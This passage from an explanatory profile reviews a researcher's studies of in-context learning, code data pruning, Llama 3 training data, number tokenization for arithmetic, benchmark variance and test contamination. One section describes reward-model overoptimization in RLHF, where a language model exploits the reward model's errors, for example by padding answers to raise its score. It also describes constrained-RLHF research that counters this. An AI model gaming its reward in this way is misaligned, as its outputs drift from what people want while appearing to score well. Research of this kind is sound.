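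That second layer had earlier served in-context learning, which might have shaped it. To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve. Its second layer still made in-context learning possible when taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. When the team switched this network to data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning appeared briefly if CIWL was still forming, but not at all if CIWL was complete.

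In their conference slides, Singh et al. say that for in-context learning to appear, it must be useful on the data, lie close to the path towards CIWL, and develop faster than CIWL. Once CIWL catches up, the two strategies compete for the first layer and CIWL wins. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", a term from game theory.

They also tested and rejected two other explanations:

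- In-context learning might be a necessary step towards CIWL. The team prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, which blocked in-context learning, and CIWL developed much as usual.
- The network might happen to start close to an in-context solution. The team identified the three first-layer heads that in-context learning had relied on and retrained the network from the same starting point with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, only slightly later.

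### A minimal model and a way to make in-context learning last

The paper's mathematical model combines two copies of the earlier toy model:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ stands for all products of the vectors' entries, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of these products. Vector a represents the first layer's role in in-context learning, d represents its role in CIWL, and b and c represent the shared subcircuits. The bracket contains the error of in-context learning plus a constant μ, and the next factor is the error of CIWL. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d.

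If μ were 0, either strategy could bring the loss to zero on its own. The team set μ to 0.1. If both errors start at about 1, the product starts at about 1.1. Perfect in-context learning reduces it to 0.1, and only CIWL can remove the rest. Once CIWL has done so, the last term pushes a to zero. The team gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes d slower to learn. In most simulations, in-context learning rose quickly and then disappeared, but in some the vectors never left the initial plateau.

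This result alone is weak evidence, because the team built the preference for CIWL and the competition into the equation. The model was more informative when its simulations showed CIWL briefly getting worse as in-context learning neared completion. The team had not noticed this in the transformer, but they found a similar dip when they checked its loss curve.

The model also implies that in-context learning should last if it is learned faster than the alternative and eventually performs as well. To remove the difficulty of matching different drawings of a character, the team made the matching example identical to the query image, and in-context learning persisted. In text, a repeated word is often the same token, which may also help in-context learning persist in language models.

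### A theory for simpler attention

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025), led by Yedi Zhang with Singh as the second of four authors, is a more mathematical study of how in-context learning develops. It analyses attention without the exponential function that normally turns scores into shares. The model received pairs of inputs x and outputs y = w · x, with a new w for each sequence, and had to predict the output for another input.

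The course of learning depended on whether the model's query and key weights were merged into one matrix or kept separate. Theorists often merge them, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) does. With merged weights, training has only two fixed points, where the weights stop changing, and the model acquires in-context learning abruptly. When the matrices are separate, as in practical transformers, the model improves in stages. If the weights start small, it learns one head at a time, moving from one saddle point to the next.

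A mathematical simplification that seems harmless can change how a model learns, and so can the choice of optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) extended the analysis to an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, and found that a model trained with it avoids the saddle points and learns all heads at once.

### How far the evidence reaches

The circuit findings come mainly from tiny networks, and some depend on the exact setup. In the coopetition experiments, a two-layer network developed in-context learning only with one way of encoding positions, although larger networks did not need it. Most practical transformers also have layers that process each item separately. When the team added these layers, the main result was similar, but with five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then returned. This made it hard to say how such networks would eventually behave.

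The heads' contributions added up in the task with 50 characters, but not in the one with 12,800. In the larger task, making one head attend more sharply improved that head's own performance but often made the whole network worse. Singh et al. suspect that the eight heads store thousands of associations in overlapping form, but call their evidence preliminary.

They checked one result at larger scale, in a 12-layer network like those of 2023. With identical images, in-context learning showed no sign of fading. But by the end of the run it had not completely faded in the comparison network either, so this is weaker evidence that it would last indefinitely. The cause of fading may vary. In the one-layer model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), regularisation causes it, whereas in Singh's 2023 experiments moderate regularisation,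 in the form of a penalty on large weights, prevented it.

### The case for studying training

Most research on how neural networks work internally examines finished models or, at best, saved versions from training. In his thesis, Singh argues that this approach can miss the interactions that produced those models. For example, the final network in the coopetition experiments shows little trace of its second layer's earlier use in another strategy. A strategy that later becomes dominant can also help an earlier one form, which Singh calls "backwards hysteresis".

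Singh recommends small mathematical models that capture how training unfolds without representing the whole network. He compares them to Newton's second law, which is strictly incorrect because of relativity but still describes most motion very well. In his models, a product of vectors acts like "and" because every part has to be right, while a product of losses acts like "or" because either strategy is enough. He hopes researchers can combine these pieces to describe other abilities.

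Singh hopes that methods from neuroscience will make AI development safer by helping researchers understand how abilities may appear or disappear as future systems train. Clamping has not yet been used for this on a large model. It would be difficult for outsiders because they would have to retrain the model, whereas progress measures need only saved versions of it. Each step of clamped training also takes about three times as much computation as the same step of a progress measure. Singh expects that clamped networks may learn quickly enough to make up the difference, as they did in his experiments.

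## Studies of large language models at Meta and with other collaborators

At Meta in 2023, Singh worked on models that were far too expensive to retrain many times, unlike the small networks in his circuit experiments. He started on Ari Morcos's data curation team, which studied which data to train models on. Collections of text and code from the internet contain more data than most training budgets can cover, so developers have to leave much of it out.

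### Long files and short tests

Singh lists two papers from this work on his homepage, both about selecting computer code. Yu Yang led the first, *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions* (2023), with Singh as second author. The team damaged code files and studied how this moved each file's embedding, the vector that a separate network assigns to the whole file. They used the results to design SCIP, a method that discards files in small clusters and files far from the centre of their cluster.

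Singh led the second paper, *Brevity is the soul of wit* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the much simpler rule of discarding the longest files. Singh and colleagues examined the Python files in The Stack, a public collection of code, and found that the longest 2% held 20% of the tokens. The five longest files had about 500,000 tokens each. The longest was a list of names and phone numbers. The fourth longest was a game of hangman, apparently written without loops, which repeated almost the same if-statement thousands of times.

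File length also partly explained how the embedding methods worked. The embedding network placed short files close together and spread long ones out. As a result, when the team sorted the files into 100 clusters, 37 of the cluster centres were very close together, and discarding files far from a centre often meant discarding long ones.

The team then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Python files after removing the longest ones. In the most drastic version, they removed half of all tokens. One pass through the remaining data gave about the same results as one pass through the full dataset, with half the compute. After 8,000 training steps on each dataset, the pruned data gave an advantage of 3.5 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.5 on MBPP, two tests that ask for short programs. By 16,000 steps, the advantage had mostly disappeared.

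This is probably due to repetition. Each training set had about 10 billion tokens before pruning, and 16,000 training steps cover about 21 billion. The model therefore went through the full set about twice and the smaller set about four times, and it learns less from a file with each repeat. The models trained on the most heavily pruned data also began to overfit short code and became worse at predicting long files they had not seen. This decline could not be measured with HumanEval and MBPP because their programs are short.

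Singh and colleagues tested the rule only in fine-tuning. They note that long, repetitive files might help earlier in training by encouraging in-context learning. This is plausible, since an induction circuit continues repeated sequences.

Kitanidis and Hunter found in *pydra* that newer embeddings of code than those in these experiments still reflect length and shared tokens more than what a program does. *GRIP* (2026) describes a selection method that explicitly corrects for length. Its developers tested it by training models with 8 and 16 billion parameters from scratch, which Singh's team could not afford to do.

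### Llama 3

Singh then joined the Llama 3 team, where he says he contributed to mathematical training data, scaling laws and evaluations. He was one of many contributors, and he lists whole sections of the paper rather than the specific decisions or experiments that were his.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the work in these areas. To find useful mathematics on the web, the team had Llama 2 label a sample of pages, then trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the rest. The team also built its own tool for extracting text from web pages, because ordinary ones can lose equations. This tool kept the text descriptions of images, for example, because many sites display equations as pictures and put the formula in the description. Mathematics and reasoning eventually made up about 25% of the training tokens, and code 17%.

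The team could not try many data mixtures on its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it trained several small models on each mixture. It used scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with model size and training, to predict how a large model would perform on each mixture. It then tested the most promising mixture on a larger model.

In an experiment relevant to Singh's research on in-context learning, the team added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of training. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but made almost no difference to the largest model. The team took this as a sign that the largest model was already good at reasoning and in-context learning. The result is only weak evidence that in-context learning survives long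 training, because the model may have learned similar problems earlier, and a test at the end of training cannot show whether the ability was once stronger.

### Optimising a reward too far

After this first stage of training, developers adjust a model to behave as people want, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

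The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model can eventually raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly favours long answers, for example, the language model may learn to pad its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges. Past a certain point, scores from the second reward model fell as scores from the first rose.

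Developers often combine several rewards, which makes it harder to know when to stop training. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this problem using two rewards. Moskovitz, then at the Gatsby Unit, led the project, and Singh was the second of seven authors. The team trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. To judge quality, the team averaged several other automatic measures of the text.

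When the team trained the model on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at peak quality its proxy point. The best combination of values for the two rewards differed from their separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated.

The usual approach adds the rewards together with fixed weights, which does nothing to stop either one from passing its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues let the weights change during training:

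max over π, min over μ ≥ 0 of: v₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

Here π is the language model's way of choosing tokens, vᵢ is its expected total for reward i, and θᵢ is the proxy point for that reward. v₀ is higher the closer the model stays to its original version. The weights μᵢ are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while keeping others within limits. If the proxy point for intent is 0.5 and the model scores 0.4, the multiplier rises and training puts more emphasis on intent. Once the score passes 0.5, the multiplier falls towards zero and training puts more emphasis on keeping the model close to its original version.

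This formula sets a minimum for each reward but no maximum, and in the experiments the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. In a stricter version, the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down when it is too high. This kept both rewards close to their proxy points. Both versions produced better text than standard RLHF, even though the team used the same number of preliminary runs to find good weights for the standard method. The stricter version did slightly better by the end and was more stable when the team trained it for three times as long. Setting its targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

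The method needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the proxy points. The experiments used a small model, two simple rewards and no human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the method as a comparison, with a language model as the reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues also pointed out that the mathematical guarantee of convergence covers only the average over training, not the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the exploitation of imperfect rewards as a central concern in RLHF.

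### How to split a number

Singh also studied how language models split long numbers into tokens, which developers decide before training. Llama 2 used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits. They split long numbers into groups of three starting from the left, whereas people place commas by counting from the right.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether this mattered for addition. DJ Strouse, then at Google DeepMind, was also one of Moskovitz's co-authors. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

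| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With grouping from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. With grouping from the left, the same method gives 0 + 6 = 6, then 208 + 945 = 1153, so 153 with 1 to carry, and finally 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. These digits are correct, but because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, they have to be regrouped from 1183, 153 and 6 into 118, 315 and 36.

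Singh and Strouse could not change how OpenAI's models split numbers, so they added commas, which always become separate tokens, to group the digits from the right. They gave the models 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Dollar signs and hash marks worked about as well as commas when they grouped digits from the right. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, nor did extra spaces. These results suggest that commas did not help simply because they are familiar or because extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers.

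On a larger set of 1,300 problems, with digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer had the same number of digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% when the answer was longer than both. Apart from a few replies that were invalid or had the wrong length, every wrong answer to these longer sums had the first three digits right and the fourth, which starts the second token, wrong. The number of carries made little difference. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model was probably following some systematic but flawed procedure, rather than just guessing from similar sums it had seen.

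GPT-3.5 largely overcame the problem when the examples showed the sum being rewritten with commas before the answer. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed was a smaller model.

These accuracies are for models from 2023 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. However, Singh notes on his homepage that others reproduced the finding about grouping in newer models, including Llama 3, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 grouped digits from the right.

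### Chance differences between models

Developers often choose between two training methods by comparing benchmark scores, but scores also vary by chance. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this chance variation. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They saved each model at 21 points in training and tested all 210 versions.

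| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score (%) | Standard deviation between runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | ±0.93 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | ±3.98 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | ±8.30 |
| MMLU, usual format | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | ±0.72 |
| MMLU, completion format | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | ±0.79 |

The last two columns are averages over all the saved versions. The confidence interval reflects the limited number of questions. For a score S on N questions, it is approximately

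±1.96 · √(S(1 − S) / N)

COPA has only 100 questions, so its interval is about eight points either way. The variation between runs was smaller than the interval on every benchmark, and is closer to what developers need for comparing two training methods on the same questions.

The 3.5-point advantage from code pruning on HumanEval amounts to about six of 164 problems. This is about three times the typical variation between runs in Madaan's study, but still a small number of problems. The comparison is rough because one study fine-tuned a finished model and the other trained from scratch.

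The format of the questions mattered too. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, normally asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. After training on 210 billion tokens, the models still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the completion format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer, scores rose steadily during training. In a larger model with 13 billion parameters, the score in the usual format jumped at about 800 billion tokens and overtook the completion score. The models had evidently acquired some of the knowledge well before they could choose the right letter. Madaan and colleagues recommend the completion format for early experiments.

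They also recommend scores based on the probability a model gives to an answer, because these varied much less between runs, relative to their average, than ordinary scores did. But a stable score is not necessarily informative. On MMLU in the usual format, the probability score was very stable even though the models were barely better than chance. On GSM8K, it tracked progress during training less consistently than the ordinary score did.

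Methods from human exam design, such as removing questions that poorly distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, did little to reduce the variation. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses variation between successive saved versions of a model as one of four criteria for judging an evaluation method.

### Test questions in the training data

A stable score can still be misleading if the model saw the test questions during training. Singh's experiments with handwritten characters had a similar ambiguity, because the model could answer correctly from the examples or from memory.

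*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which Singh wrote with joint first author Muhammed Yusuf Kocyigit and other colleagues, examines how much overlap between a test question and the training data should count as a leak. It compares four definitions, all based on finding the same run of at least eight tokens in both places. Three came from earlier work and count all the matching parts of a question. The new one counts only the longest match, as a share of the whole question, so it is less likely to flag a question because of several common phrases from unrelated documents.

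The team judged each definition by its effect on scores. They removed the questions it flagged and calculated

estimated gain = score on all questions − score on the remaining questions

If a model scores 60% on the full test but 50% on the unflagged questions, the estimated gain is 10 points. The team divided this gain by its expected random error and, for each model and test, chose the cut-off that gave the clearest effect.

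They applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the first Llama series and three from Pythia, a family of open research models. Counting the longest match worked best overall and showed significant gains on ten of the benchmarks. For the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Earlier reports had often found little or no effect, and Singh and colleagues think this was partly because those reports defined contamination too strictly. Definitions that required matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one appearance in the training data, missed questions that seemed to have helped.

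The team found no significant gain from overlap on COPA and another benchmark, SIQA, even though it flagged up to about half of their questions. Larger models often benefited more from leaked material, perhaps because they could use looser matches. In one case, a question about "57 cars and 73 motorcycles" resembled a training text with the same number of motorcycles but 84 cars. Of the four Llama models, only the two larger ones answered it correctly. On easier benchmarks, smaller models benefited more, probably because the larger ones already did well without help.

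The estimates could be too high, as the team partly acknowledges. Flagged questions might simply be easier, so the model would do better on them even without a leak. Choosing the cut-off with the clearest effect could also exaggerate the gain. On the other hand, searching for matching text misses paraphrases. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites 2024 experiments in which altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean data of the same kind.

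Suspected leaks also appeared in *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), a mathematics benchmark that Singh helped create. It contains 5,409 problems from US competitions, sorted into six levels of difficulty. Albert Yue and Singh contributed equally. On the 197 hardest problems with answers that software could check, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 41.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.6%. Models have since become far better at mathematics. Llama models did slightly better on the hardest problems than on somewhat easier ones, and sometimes switched to the right answer without explanation, so the team suspected that the problems had been in the models' training data.

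### Finished models and small experiments

The most direct way to measure how leaked test questions affect a model's scores is to train the same model with and without them. Singh and colleagues cite a study that did this and found modest gains, but its models had only 124 million parameters. Their own study covered a model about 500 times larger, which leaks may affect more, but they could not show that the leaks caused the higher scores.

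The arithmetic study has the same limitation. Singh and Strouse changed the input and showed that grouping affected the answers, but they could not observe how training had produced the error. They say the ideal experiment would train the same model several times, with a different way of splitting numbers each time. This would be too expensive for most universities. A fair comparison would also be difficult, because three-digit tokens fit more numbers into the same training budget, so one model would be trained on more data than another.

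Singh could change his small networks freely, which let him test what caused in-context learning to appear and fade, but those networks learned only the tasks he gave them. Studying models that people already used revealed accidental leaks and an error that always begins at the fourth digit, which someone designing a small experiment would have had little reason to look for.

The ten training runs in Madaan's study fall between these approaches. They were large enough to evaluate with ordinary benchmarks and controlled enough to isolate the effect of the starting weights. By a common rule of thumb, all ten together took less than 1% of the computation Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.
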